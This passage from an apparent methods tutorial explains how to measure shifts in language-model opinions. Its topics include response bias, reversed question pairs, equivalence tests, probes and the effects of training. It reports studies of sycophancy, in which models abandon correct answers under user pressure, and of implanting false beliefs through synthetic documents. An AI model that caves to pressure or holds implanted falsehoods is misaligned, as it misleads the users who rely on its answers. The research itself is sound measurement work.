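- GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so any effect of the question's form should have been easy to see. The fitted offset was −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.09. This is good evidence that its answers were robust.
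- Gemini 3 Flash was close to a tie on only three dilemmas. The fit suggests two opposing pulls, worth −1.2 in log-odds toward the word "no" and +0.4 toward the first option, which the average mostly hid.
- Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning had an $s$ of 0.03. Its answers were so decisive that the data could say little about the size of $m$.

Parikh's results show the same problem at the bottom of the scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with 24% of the neutral questions and 4% of those ending in "right?", a fall of 20 points. When the prompt named both options, the model agreed with only 2% of the neutral questions, so "right?" could lower the rate by no more than two points. When the neutral question was "Should I go with Luna?", agreement fell from 59% to 8%. This fall is about two and a half times as large as the first in points, but only 1.4 times as large in log-odds (2.8 compared with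 2.0).

The baseline can change the apparent direction of an effect. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with 56% of neutral questions that named both options, and adding "right?" raised this to 85%. When the neutral question was "Should I go with Luna?", the model already agreed 100% of the time, and "right?" lowered agreement by 1 point. Across the models, a wording that raised neutral agreement by 10 points raised agreement under "right?" by only about 6, so the measured effect was about 4 points lower. Comparing "right?" with "maybe?" avoided most of this problem, since "maybe?" drew more agreement in nearly every model under all three wordings.

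The researcher should use a pilot run, separate from the main measurement, to choose items that start between about 0.20 and 0.80. If the researcher uses the same noisy readings to select items and to set their baseline, items selected for low scores will tend to rise on the next reading even without an intervention. Parikh checked for a similar error by estimating the neutral rate from half of the replies and the effect from the other half, and the relationship between the two was almost unchanged. Parikh also made no claims about direction for models that agreed with fewer than 10% of the neutral questions.

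### A decision rule

Before seeing the results, the researcher has to set a smallest shift of interest, which is the smallest change that would matter for the question being studied. No threshold, in any unit, separates a real shift from noise in every study, because a six-point shift can be stable in one study and smaller than the effect of a control text in another. For the car ban, the smallest shift of interest might be 0.05 in probability, or 20% of the prompted shift. It should depend on how the result will be used, since a five-point change may be trivial in a casual comparison of models but serious in a system that advises millions of voters.

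Researchers can also use this limit to test for the absence of an effect. An interval that includes zero is not enough to show this, because it may also include large shifts. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out both a rise and a fall as large as the limit. It uses two one-sided tests at the 5% level, and both succeed when the 90% interval lies entirely between −0.05 and +0.05.

The 90% interval for the difference between the essay and the control text runs from −0.012 to 0.052. It includes zero but extends just past the limit of 0.05, so the study neither establishes a shift nor rules out one of 0.05 or more. With 80 items and the same mean and standard deviation, the interval would run from −0.002 to 0.042, which would rule out a shift that large. If the true difference is zero, about 50 items give an 80% chance of ruling out a shift of 0.05 or more, but lowering the limit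 to 0.02 requires about 310 items for the same chance.

The full procedure is as follows:

1. Set the smallest shift of interest, the main unit, the items and the control intervention in advance. The limit should be larger than the change between two baseline runs.
2. Subtract the control shift from the intervention shift on each item, and calculate an interval that allows for related items. Claim a shift only if the interval excludes zero, and call it large enough to matter only if the whole interval lies beyond the limit. If the study tests many models or topics, correct for the number of tests.
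3. Check that both wordings of the reversed pair move toward the same side. The essay passes, with rises of 0.07 and 0.05. A rise from 0.60 to 0.78 on "Ban cars?" and a fall from 0.80 to 0.74 on "Allow cars?" would give the same average of 0.76, but would point to a change in response bias.
4. Repeat the test on new items, with the wording and readout already fixed. In Parikh's study, the rank correlation between a model's release order and the effect of "right?" was −0.50 with the original neutral question, −0.32 when the prompt named both options, and −0.11 with "Should I go with Luna?", so a trend that is clear in one wording may be weak or absent in another.
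5. Claim that the intervention had no effect of interest only if the equivalence test succeeds on items with room to move. If neither a shift nor its absence passes, report the interval and call the result inconclusive.

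## When an intervention changes the answering and not the opinion

A before-and-after comparison removes a response bias that stays the same. If a model always favours "no" by the same amount, subtracting the first reading from the second cancels it. In the notation of the reversed pair, the probability of "yes" to "Ban cars?" is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{z}{2} + \tfrac{b}{2}$, so an intervention changes it by

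$$\Delta p_+ = \frac{\Delta z + \Delta b}{2}$$

The starting value of $b$ cancels out, but any change in $b$ remains, and we cannot distinguish it from a change in $z$ using a single question.

Suppose the invented model has a hostile conversation with a user who disputes everything it writes. Afterwards it answers "yes" less often to both questions:

| | "Yes" to "Ban cars?" | "Yes" to "Allow cars?" | $z$ | $b$ |
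|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the conversation | 0.60 | 0.20 | +0.40 | −0.20 |
| After the conversation | 0.50 | 0.10 | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| If support had really fallen | 0.50 | 0.30 | +0.20 | −0.20 |

$z$ has not changed, and the whole drop on "Ban cars?" comes from a stronger pull toward "no". Someone who asked only that question could mistake the drop for a loss of support for the ban. The last row shows a real loss of support, which gives the same answer to "Ban cars?" but moves the answer to "Allow cars?" in the opposite direction.

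A control conversation removes the change in $b$ only if it changes $b$ by the same amount, which a friendly chat of equal length would not do. A hostile conversation about a cake recipe is a better control, though it may push the model toward "no" by a different amount. Hasan and colleagues report that calibration methods can often remove a yes/no bias, but a correction estimated before the conversation may not match the bias after it.

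The choice of scale also matters when $b$ moves this much. In log-odds, the model's stance rises from 0.90 to 1.10 after the conversation, even though $z$ stays at +0.40. If the log-odds stance had stayed at 0.90 while the pull toward "no" grew by the same amount, the two pro-ban probabilities would be 0.45 and 0.88, and $z$ would drop to +0.33. So a small change in $z$ alongside a large change in $b$ is weak evidence of a changed opinion, and the researcher should check it on both scales.

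### The shift toward "no" under pressure

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) measured how $b$ changes when a user pushes back. Their protocol, SycoLens, gives a model a short transcript containing a question, the model's earlier answer, one line from the user, and a request to answer again. The control deletes only the user's line. The effect of the line is the share of answers that change with it minus the share that change without it.

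The control matters because models sometimes change an answer when the program simply prompts them again. On longer arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so up to 26% of the time. Without the control, researchers would have attributed those changes to the user.

Huang and Zhang ran about 760,000 replays on eleven closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models judged whether the narrators of 240 short accounts had acted wrongly or acceptably, and six also solved arithmetic problems. Some user lines asserted the opposite verdict, such as "I'm certain this was wrong." Others disputed the answer without naming a verdict, such as "I don't think your answer is right." The models gave their new answer as a free reply ending in a fixed verdict line, a yes/no answer, or a choice between two lettered verdicts.

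The yes/no questions came in two wordings, "wrong" and "acceptable", and in both answer orders. The paper's measure of yes/no bias has the same formula as $b$. On the moral questions, this bias never exceeded 0.07 in either direction without pressure. Under pressure, it moved measurably toward "no" in 37 of 90 combinations of model and user line, and toward "yes" in 9. The largest shift was −0.26, in Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the user was "certain" of the opposite verdict. On the arithmetic problems, the average shift was −0.14 when the user was "fairly confident" and −0.20 when the user was "certain".

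These figures cover ten models. Huang and Zhang added GPT-6 Astra after finalizing the main tests, and it changed its answer in only 2 of 24,000 replays.

At least part of the shift toward "no" under pressure depends on what the user wrote. The rest may come from a slight preference for "no" that the model already had. This preference has no visible effect when the model is sure an act was acceptable, because it still answers "no" to "Was it wrong?" and "yes" to "Was it acceptable?". Once the user has brought the model close to switching, the preference can tip the answer. Huang and Zhang tested whether it explains the whole shift, using arithmetic problems where the answers to both wordings could still change. On these problems, a constant preference should cancel out when one kind of pressure is compared with another. In all six models, however, opposing opinions pushed the answers further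 toward "no" than bare disputes did.

The shift depended on which answer was replayed, so a researcher could not correct for it by subtracting a constant. For one model and user line, it was −0.13 when the replayed answer was the model's usual one and +0.18 when it was the less usual one.

The change in bias rarely explained the whole effect. If a study uses only one wording, its measured change in verdict includes half of the change in $b$, or up to 13 points. That half was as large as the actual change in verdict in only 1 of 60 combinations. So the pressure did change verdicts, and the pull toward "no" mainly distorted the apparent size of the change.

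#### How the format changes the ranking

The answer format also affected which models looked most easily swayed. In free replies, the ranking of models under opposing opinions was almost uncorrelated with their ranking under disputes (average rank correlation −0.01). GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control when the user was fairly confident of the opposite verdict, and 5 points more often when the user doubted its answer. For Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points, respectively.

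With yes/no answers, the correlation between the two rankings rose to 0.65. It was 0.34 when Huang and Zhang used only the wording in which a changed verdict is a "yes", and so cannot come from a pull toward "no". They report the two values as a range, because the yes/no format mixes any shared trait, such as readiness to give in, with the bias that the pressure causes.

The effects on individual models also differed by format. The same expression of doubt moved Haiku 4.5 by 22 points in free replies but only 4 in yes/no answers, while a "certain" opinion moved Sonnet 4.6 about 15 points more in yes/no answers. Model rankings were similar across formats for opposing opinions, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.93, but much less so for disputes, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.63. A yes/no study of the car ban could therefore rank models quite differently from a study of free replies, depending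 on how its simulated users argue.

#### What remains after removing the bias

Comparing results with a matched control can still mislead if the intervention changes the control rate. In another experiment, Huang and Zhang replaced the model's earlier answer with either a verdict alone or a verdict with reasons. When the planted verdict was one the model rarely gave, adding reasons barely changed how often the model abandoned it under pressure. But the model abandoned it less often in the control, so the difference between the two rates grew. A researcher who looked only at that difference would conclude that reasons make a model easier to sway. Researchers should always report the two rates separately.

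A change of verdict can also have different causes. On the arithmetic problems, Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers under pressure far more often than correct ones, by 51 points when the user was fairly confident. It often recalculated first, and the share of its replies with visible working rose from 15% in the control to 70–91% for four of the six civil lines. When the user expressed the same fairly confident opinion to Haiku 4.5, it gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, and it switched 98% of the time when it showed no working. Shifts of equal size could therefore come from checking in one model and deference in another. The car ban question has no correct answer, so a researcher would need to look for new reasons in the replies to tell the two apart.

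The comparison with the invented conversation is limited because Huang and Zhang counted sampled answers, not logprobs, and each replay contained only one line of pressure. Their two insults moved the moral verdicts by only about 2 to 3 points on average, compared with 12 to 13 for opposing opinions. So if a hostile conversation shifts a score, the disagreement in it probably contributes more than the rudeness.

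### When the question disturbs the state

A conversation may change how the model reacts to being asked without changing its leaning. In Martorell and Bianchi's mood experiment, the rating question itself shifted the internal measurements, called probes, by about 3 standard deviations, and the ratings mostly reflected the model's state after that shift.

The mismatch also affected trends over time. Over ten turns, the models' ratings of their own happiness, interest and focus rose on average. But the probe readings from the replies before each question fell for all three, by 0.33 to 0.63 standard deviations. A researcher with only the ratings would have reported that the models were becoming happier.

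Within a turn, the happiness rating was weakly and positively associated with the earlier probe reading in all eight models. When the probe reading was one standard deviation higher, the rating was 0.05 to 0.18 higher. For the other three states, only 9 of 24 associations were significant, and two of those were negative. A model's ratings of itself also correlated almost as strongly with its ratings of the user as with its ratings of "the assistant", so its apparent self-reports may partly reflect the general tone of the conversation.

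How much of this applies to opinions is uncertain. The probe at the answer position may partly detect the number the model is about to give. Moods also differ from stances, because a mood rating is supposed to describe a state that exists before the question, while a stance, as defined here, is how the model answers under stated conditions, including that someone asks. A large internal change when the question is asked is therefore not necessarily an error in the case of a stance.

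Martorell and Bianchi's experimental design does carry over. They compared the start of an answer to the question with the start of the next ordinary reply, so that the two positions differed only in the message before them. For the car ban, a researcher with an open-weight model could train a probe on replies for and against the ban and read it before and after the question, both with and without the hostile conversation. If the question moves the probe by the same amount in both conditions, the disturbance from asking cancels when the researcher compares them. If the amounts differ, some of the shift in the score arose when the researcher asked the question. The researcher should also ask an unrelated question at the same point, to see whether any question would have the same effect.

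### What training can change

Fine-tuning can change a score in more ways, because it alters the model itself. Besides the model's views, it can change which words the model starts its answers with, how often it refuses, how readily it says yes regardless of the question, and how extreme its probabilities are.

Signal detection theory helps to separate some of these changes. It describes a judge who reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the judge distinguishes signal from noise, and the criterion, $c$, measures where the threshold lies. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas, with $H$ for the hit rate, $F$ for the false-alarm rate and $\Phi^{-1}$ for the inverse of the normal distribution function:

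$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

On factual yes/no items, $H$ is the rate of "yes" when the right answer is yes, and $F$ is the rate of "yes" when it is no. A positive $c$ means a reluctance to say "yes". Two invented training runs show the difference:

| | "Yes" on yes items | "Yes" on no items | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
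| Before training | 0.97 | 0.03 | 3.76 | 0.00 |
| After run A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 3.61 | 0.52 |
| After run B | 0.85 | 0.15 | 2.07 | 0.00 |

Run A mainly made the model more reluctant to say "yes". Run B did not change how readily the model says "yes", but its answers now separate true from false less well. Average accuracy can hide a bias like run A's, because gains on "no" items offset losses on "yes" items. Hasan and colleagues therefore score a model by the lower of its accuracies on "yes" items and "no" items.

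#### The same information, read out differently

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used these measures to test whether post-training, meaning all the training that turns a base model into an assistant, changes what a model represents or how it converts that into an answer. Laubrock compared six open-weight base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions, measuring the log-odds of two answer words after an identical prompt. The main comparisons included only models that put at least 30% of their probability on those two words.

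The clearest case concerned negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5, a probe on the internal activations perfectly separated true statements from false ones, but both models almost always answered "False." The $d'$ of the log-odds was only 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus, where the negative value means that true statements tended to score lower than false ones. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, raised $d'$ to 3.36 and 4.54. The probes were perfect both before and after, so the better answers are not evidence that the models learned geography.

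Post-training could also make answers worse. When the models judged whether a person or an AI had written German texts, $d'$ fell by 0.34 on average. Probes that Laubrock trained on the text positions of one version of a model worked almost as well on the other version, but probes transferred much less well at the position where the model forms its answer. In some cases, training also changed how the lower layers represented the text itself, so its effects were not limited to how the model turns stored information into an answer. A probe also shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it.

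Reversed pairs would not catch every change of this kind. If training alters which features of a question push the model toward "yes", $z$ can move just as it would after a change of opinion. Laubrock could call some answers misread because the statements were true or false. An opinion on the car ban can't be checked that way, so the researcher has to rely on agreement with a second readout.

#### A change of scale

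Laubrock also found that post-training stretched the log-odds. Among texts of the same class, their standard deviation was 0.21 to 0.53 in the base models and 0.61 to 2.89 in the post-trained ones. The stretching also affected how the models responded when Laubrock told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. That difference should move an ideal judge's log-odds by $\ln 16$, or 2.77. The base models moved by 0.18 to 1.40, and five of the six post-trained models moved by 3.67 to 10.93. Relative to the spread of each model's own scores, the increase in those five was much smaller, and in the sixth the shift fell. Raw log-odds are therefore a poor basis for comparing a model before and after heavy training.

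A change of scale can imitate a change of opinion. On a set of unrelated yes/no items, the researcher can fit a line to the log-odds of "yes" before and after training:

$$L_{\text{after}} \approx a + k\,L_{\text{before}}$$

The intercept $a$ captures a general change in readiness to say "yes", and the slope $k$ captures stretching or flattening of the log-odds. If $a$ is 0 and $k$ is 0.5, the line predicts that the log-odds will go from 0.41 to 0.20 for "Ban cars?" and from −1.39 to −0.69 for "Allow cars?". That lowers $z$ from +0.40 to +0.22 without any change specific to cars, so only a departure from the predicted values is evidence of a changed opinion on the ban. A mechanical flattening and a real loss of conviction on every subject would produce the same fit. The method also assumes that the training did not change most opinions on the unrelated items.

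#### Learning the task without learning an answer

Laubrock's training experiment shows how much practice with a question format alone can change a model's answers. Each run trained the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 conversations. Some runs added 1,994 judgments of whether a news text came from a person or an AI, with labels that were correct, random, or based on a stereotype about formal writing. Another run instead added an unrelated judgment about the topic of the same texts.

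The model learned nothing useful about authorship from random labels. Its $d'$ on new articles was 0.13, compared with 4.28 after training on correct labels. But training on random labels raised the combined probability of the two answer words to nearly 1, from between 0.65 and 0.76 in the runs without authorship questions. It also shifted the criterion unpredictably, to values between −1.10 and +2.33 across three repetitions. A study of opinions could mistake such a shift for a new opinion learned in training.

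Training on correctly labelled news also made the model judge short chat messages worse than chance ($d'$ of −0.58), because the features that indicate AI writing in news indicated human writing in chats. A researcher who trains a model on yes/no answers in favour of the car ban should also train one model on the same questions with random answers and another on an unrelated yes/no task. A shift that all three models share comes from the format or the added training.

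Training a model on documents that assert a false fact can make it worse at separating true from false statements on subjects the documents never mention. Training on an unfamiliar but accurate subject may do the same. A fall in $d'$ on factual items is therefore a sign that the score has become less dependable, but the false content may not be the cause.

### Telling the cases apart

The researcher runs the same five checks before and after the intervention. The table shows the typical result when only one thing has changed:

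| What changed | Reversed pair on cars | Unrelated pairs | Factual items | Coverage | Free text on cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion on cars | $z$ moves | Steady | Steady | Steady | Moves with $z$ |
| Readiness to say "yes" | $b$ moves | $b$ moves | $c$ moves | Steady | Steady |
| Scale of the log-odds | $z$ and $b$ shrink or grow | Same pattern | More or less extreme, same order | Steady | Side mostly steady |
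| Answer format | Either may move | Either may move | Either measure may move | Usually falls or rises | Position steady, wording differs |
| Knowledge of facts | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | $d'$ falls | Steady | Factual errors appear |

The unrelated pairs are the decisive check for the hostile conversation. If $b$ also falls by about 0.20 on electronic line calls in tennis, the conversation made the model generally more inclined to say "no". If $b$ falls only on cars, the model may have come to favour a middle option, such as the congestion charge mentioned earlier. Free-text answers can test this, because a model with that view should mention the charge.

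Flattened probabilities produce more wrong answers in sampling, so on factual items a $d'$ based on sampled answers falls even if the model's knowledge is unchanged. A fall in $d'$ should therefore be checked against the AUC of the log-odds, which avoids this problem. If every item with the answer "yes" still has higher log-odds than every item with the answer "no", only the scale has changed.

Interventions often change several things at once, and then no single row of the table fits. For example, a text may persuade the model slightly, make it hedge more, and increase its bias toward "no". The researcher can still report $\Delta z$ and $\Delta b$ separately, each with the interval and control described earlier. If coverage changes, the researcher should first extend the token list or score whole replies, because the other checks depend on coverage.

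### Does the difference matter to users?

Users never see $z$. A person who asks "Should cities ban private cars?" gets fewer "yes" answers after the hostile conversation, whatever the cause, so a study of what users read should report the change in $b$ as a separate result. The bias can also affect accuracy. In the legal tasks that Braun tested, its effect depended largely on the errors the models were already making with the neutral question.

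The effect on users depends on how they word the question. If half ask about banning cars and half about allowing them, the pro-ban share of answers is 70% both before and after the conversation. It falls from 64% to 58% if 80% ask about banning, and rises from 76% to 82% if 80% ask about allowing. The researcher can weight the two wordings by how often people use them and report the resulting change.

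A stronger pull toward "no" can do harm even when these effects balance. If one person asks "Is this dose safe?" and another asks "Is this dose dangerous?", a model that answers "no" to both misleads one of them. Asking the model for a full sentence, or asking it both questions, may fix this problem but would do nothing about a changed opinion.

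## Whether the score predicts open answers and behaviour

Suppose the invented model receives further training on documents that favour the car ban. Its average probability for the pro-ban side rises from 0.70 to 0.85, which is 60% of the shift that telling it to support the ban would produce. Both wordings of the reversed pair move toward the ban, the response bias stays the same, and training on neutral documents has no such effect. The researcher now knows that the model answers this closed question differently. Learning whether it also writes and decides differently takes further tests, listed here from the least to the most demanding:

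1. **Related items.** The researcher asks closed questions about congestion charges, street parking and pedestrian zones.
2. **Unforced writing.** The researcher requests an article about city traffic without requiring a position.
3. **Resistance.** The researcher repeats the question after a counter-argument, or under an instruction to oppose the ban.
4. **Choices in other tasks.** The model plans the revival of a shopping street, and the researcher counts how often the plan removes cars although nobody mentioned a ban.

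A model can fail an easier test and pass a harder one, so a study should report the results separately.

### Related items

A model that has merely learned the answer to one question should not change its answers to others. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, the training replies were immediate reactions to everyday events, but afterwards all ten models also chose the trained belief more often on other kinds of items, such as how to cope with a setback or explain it. The average rise was 14 to 24 percentage points.

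Some of that rise can come from training of any kind. In three of the models, training on neutral replies raised the choice of one belief, being worthy, by 14 to 24 points. Training on replies that expressed the belief added another 5 to 17 points.

If the model's answer to a single related item doesn't change after training, that is weak evidence against a wider change, because people's opinions don't always go together either. Someone may support the car ban but oppose higher parking fees because they hurt poorer drivers. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had five models answer a values survey as residents of 65 countries. They grouped the countries by their scores on six cultural dimensions, then tried to recover the groups from fewer dimensions. When they used only a few, recovery was close to chance for both the models' answers and real survey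 data. The researcher should choose the related items before training, preferably using surveys that show which traffic policies the same people tend to support.

### Forced choice and free writing

A model that must answer yes or no will produce a score even if it would never take a side on its own. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested this objection on ten models in use in January 2024. They used the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, which allows four answers to each and no neutral option. Ten of the twelve earlier studies they reviewed had pressed models to pick one of the four.

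Without instructions to choose an answer, the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave a valid answer to 75.8% of the propositions. Llama 2 7B gave valid answers to 6.5%, and Zephyr and three of the four GPT models gave none. In 95 of the 100 invalid replies that the researchers read, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, and 63 contained arguments for both sides. Instructions to choose raised the GPT-3.5 models' share of valid answers to at least 80.6%, but had almost no effect on the GPT-4 models.

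The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B for longer texts, such as a blog post about each proposition. For 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 agreed under most of the multiple-choice wordings but disagreed in most of its texts. The same happened with Mistral for 23 propositions. The prompts for the texts still required a clear stance, so this comparison does not test what the models write when they are free not to take one.

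No answer changed from disagreement in the multiple-choice format to agreement in the essays. If the models' political opinions differed between the two formats, some answers would probably have changed in each direction, so a response bias is a likely cause of at least part of the result. The models may have favoured "agree" in the multiple-choice format, or disagreement when they wrote essays. Röttger and colleagues mention the second possibility. The bias would also affect their finding that the texts were more right-leaning and libertarian, because extra disagreement moves the score away from whichever side most of the propositions favour. Testing reversed propositions would have helped distinguish a response bias from a difference in political opinion.

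Mazeika and colleagues forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued those lives unequally. More recently, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare 11 countries in pairs, in both orders. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, it again favoured some countries. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" in every comparison, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50.

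They conclude that the way of asking largely constructs such preferences. The data also fit another explanation: the model has learned to give the neutral answer whenever it is available, but still leans to one side when it isn't. That lean would matter in an application that forces a choice. The researcher in the car example can check whether the model favours the neutral answer by adding "No preference" as an option in a separate run. If the model gives "No preference" a probability of 0.75, the ban 0.20 and free access 0.05, the ban's share of the committed answers is still 0.80, but the model would usually answer "No preference".

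#### What balanced questions can recover

Defenders of closed questions reply that the instability comes largely from unbalanced forms, and that a model's profile is stable once a study averages over wordings and orders. Some evidence supports this. Huang's balanced yes/no estimates correlated at 0.87 with free-text decisions on the same dilemmas. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) cites Moore and colleagues (2024), who found that large models make consistent value judgments across paraphrases, languages and types of question. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a similar finding by Rozado, that models' political bias keeps its direction across questionnaires.

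Röttger and colleagues tested two models with ten paraphrases, and each model always stayed in the same quadrant of the political compass. Quadrants are coarse, though, and within its quadrant each model moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test.

The reply rebuts the claim that closed answers are just noise, but not the objection that the model is forced to answer. A balanced form still requires an answer, and Huang's free-text prompts also required a decision. A model could choose the pro-ban side in every wording and still never argue for it unless someone made it choose.

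Testing whether the score predicts open answers requires prompts that don't demand a yes or no. The researcher could ask the invented model for 200 articles about traffic in a medium-sized city, before and after training, and count how many recommend a ban, oppose one, discuss it neutrally or don't mention it. If the number recommending a ban rises from 10 to 40, the training has affected what users will read. If it stays at 10 while the score rises to 0.85, the researcher can claim a change only in answers to closed questions.

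### Resistance to challenge

Two interventions can produce the same answers to simple questions but differ in how deeply they implant a belief in the model. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 24 false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. It compared putting the false fact in the prompt, directly editing a small part of the model's weights, and synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model on generated documents that refer to the fact as if it were true.

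The researchers first asked for rough estimates that depended only indirectly on the false fact. To estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, for example, a model has to consider how long ovens last at their operating temperature. Both the prompted and the document-trained models reasoned from the false fact, but the models with edited weights mostly did not. The researchers then asked the models to criticise a text containing the fact, or had another model argue against the fact. The prompted models often abandoned it, while the document-trained ones largely kept it. In one transcript, a document-trained Qwen3-32B still gave 450°F after almost 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

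A plausible explanation is that both methods give the model an oven temperature to use, and a challenge calls that temperature into question while a budget question does not. When challenged, the prompted model can return to 350°F because its weights still make that answer more likely, whereas document training has changed the weights. Even after document training, false facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained brittle.

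An opinion on cars has no correct value, and changing it can be a sensible response to a good argument. Triedman and Shmatikov gave nine models arguments written by people on 107 disputed issues. Without arguments, the model took the same side in at least 95% of its answers for 222 of 575 combinations of model and issue. Arguments changed every model's stance on many issues. They occasionally backfired, as when arguments against a TikTok ban increased Llama 3.1 8B's support for the ban by 12.2%.

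Arguments can also change whether a model answers at all. Claude Opus 4 refused 83.3% of the questions about its stance on gun control, but far fewer when the prompt included any arguments, even balanced ones. The researcher should therefore count refusals here too, and compare the effect of an argument with that of a challenge that gives no reasons, such as "Are you sure?"

The original model has to be given the same challenge. Suppose an essay against the ban lowers the trained model's probability from 0.85 to 0.62 and the original model's from 0.70 to 0.40. Both probabilities fall a lot, but the gap between them in log-odds is about 0.9 both before and after the essay, so the essay hasn't removed the effect of training.

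#### Opposing instructions

In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters toward "Thinking" (logic and consistency) or "Feeling" (empathy and personal values), two poles of the Myers-Briggs personality scheme. They then prompted the models to take the opposite preference and observed how they interpreted remarks, chose between gambles and responded to offers. They classified the trained shift as retained in 102 of 138 comparisons, meaning that the prompt did not push the model past the original model's unprompted level. In the other 36, the shift reversed.

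The count of 102 includes cases with no shift to retain. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, always chose the faster route in a travel task, with or without training. About 26 of the 102 have a trained or combined shift of zero in the published figures. Without them, 76 of 112 shifts (68%) kept their direction, compared with the roughly half that chance alone might give.

The criterion also compares a prompted model with an unprompted one, so it can underestimate the lasting effect of training. In the published figures for the interpretation tasks, when both models get the same opposing prompt, the trained model still differs from the original in the trained direction in 41 of 42 comparisons, compared with 33 under the paper's criterion. Many of the 41 differences are only a few percentage points, but their consistency is better evidence of a lasting effect than the overall figure of 102.

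Questionnaire answers followed the instructions much more closely. After Feeling training, Llama 3.2 3B chose the Feeling answer to 82.6% of 46 questions. A Thinking prompt lowered this to 10.9%, one question more than the untrained model's 8.7% under the same prompt. In a task where the models chose between two machines with uncertain payoffs, the Thinking prompt left a gap of 12.3 percentage points between the trained and untrained models. Answers to a closed question about the car ban could similarly suggest that an instruction had erased the effect of training when the training still partly affected the model's decisions.

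### Role-play and internal signs of belief

A known-stance prompt can raise the score without giving the model the belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tried to measure the difference between a raised score and a belief. The researchers had models play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin, and tested statements that the character would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light.

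They used a truth probe on the model's internal activations, with a scale from 0, the average for false statements, to 1, the average for true ones. They also put a false claim into the model's own earlier reply and objected, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A separate question tested whether the model would reason from the claim. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Training | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim | Probe shift |
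|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 replies written in character | 14% | 35% | +0.05 |
| Open Character Training | 62% | 70% | +0.12 |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% | +0.28 |

Open Character Training uses a written description of the character's outlook and further training on the model's descriptions of itself. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples, in this case bad medical advice.

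The model trained on 300 replies identified itself as the character 98% of the time, yet it usually withdrew the character's false beliefs when challenged, often while staying in character. It defended true statements 65% of the time, so a general tendency to give in cannot fully explain the withdrawals.

The last row of the table is less comparable with the others than it looks, because its probe shift covers statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities, while its behavioural rates come from 390 statements in 13 categories, none of which are the characters' historical beliefs. The probe may also respond to how plausible or coherent a statement sounds. Still, Open Character Training produced about as much defence under challenge as emergent misalignment did, but less than half the probe shift, so defence does not directly measure what the probe detects.

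Slocum and colleagues appear to contradict these findings on prompts. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a character prompt caused little internal change, but Slocum and colleagues found that ordinary truth probes classified prompted false facts as true. The prompts may explain the difference, because Slocum and colleagues' prompts state the false fact, while a character prompt describes a person from whom the model has to infer it. Slocum and colleagues also trained stricter probes on a mixture of implanted true and false facts. These probes identified most of the false facts, including those implanted by training on documents, and missed only some of the most plausible ones. A result from a single probe is therefore weak evidence of belief.

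### Choices where nobody names the issue

The most demanding test is whether the score predicts decisions in tasks that do not mention the issue. The study of first-person reactions found some links of this kind. On factual questions, models that had learned to react as if incapable gave "I don't know" 6.8 to 15.8 percentage points more probability than models that had learned to react as if capable. Even on questions that both versions could answer correctly, the "incapable" version gave this option 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the "capable" one. Models trained on the belief that they are worthless were 6.9 to 15.3 percentage points less likely to state a need of their own.

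Other predictions failed. The belief of being unlovable had no clear effect on behaviour, and none of the beliefs changed conformity. In a negotiation, models with positive beliefs accepted unfavourable divisions more often, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The researchers also measured "behaviour" by the likelihood that models assigned to prewritten replies, and did not have the models generate their own. The results therefore relate one likelihood score to another, and provide little evidence of what a model would do with tools or over a long task.

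The correlations that studies report tend to be low, as in Shen and colleagues' comparison of values and behaviour. Sturgeon and colleagues found a correlation of 0.21 between a statement's truth-probe score and whether the model defended it. The model defended statements one standard deviation below the average probe score about 7% of the time, and those one standard deviation above it 27% of the time. That difference is clear, but the probe score accounts for only about 4% of the variation in whether the model defended a statement (the square of the correlation).

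Noise in the measurements makes such correlations look weaker than they are. If $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the reliabilities of the score and the behavioural measure, from 0 to 1, the expected correlation is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y}$$

Suppose the true correlation between the invented model's scores and its plans, across many traffic issues, is 0.60, and that the score has a reliability of 0.9 but a single plan per issue has a reliability of only 0.3. The observed correlation would then be about 0.31. Averaging ten plans per issue would raise the plans' reliability to 0.81 and the observed correlation to 0.51. Sturgeon and colleagues sampled each exchange once, so their correlation of 0.21 probably understates the link somewhat.

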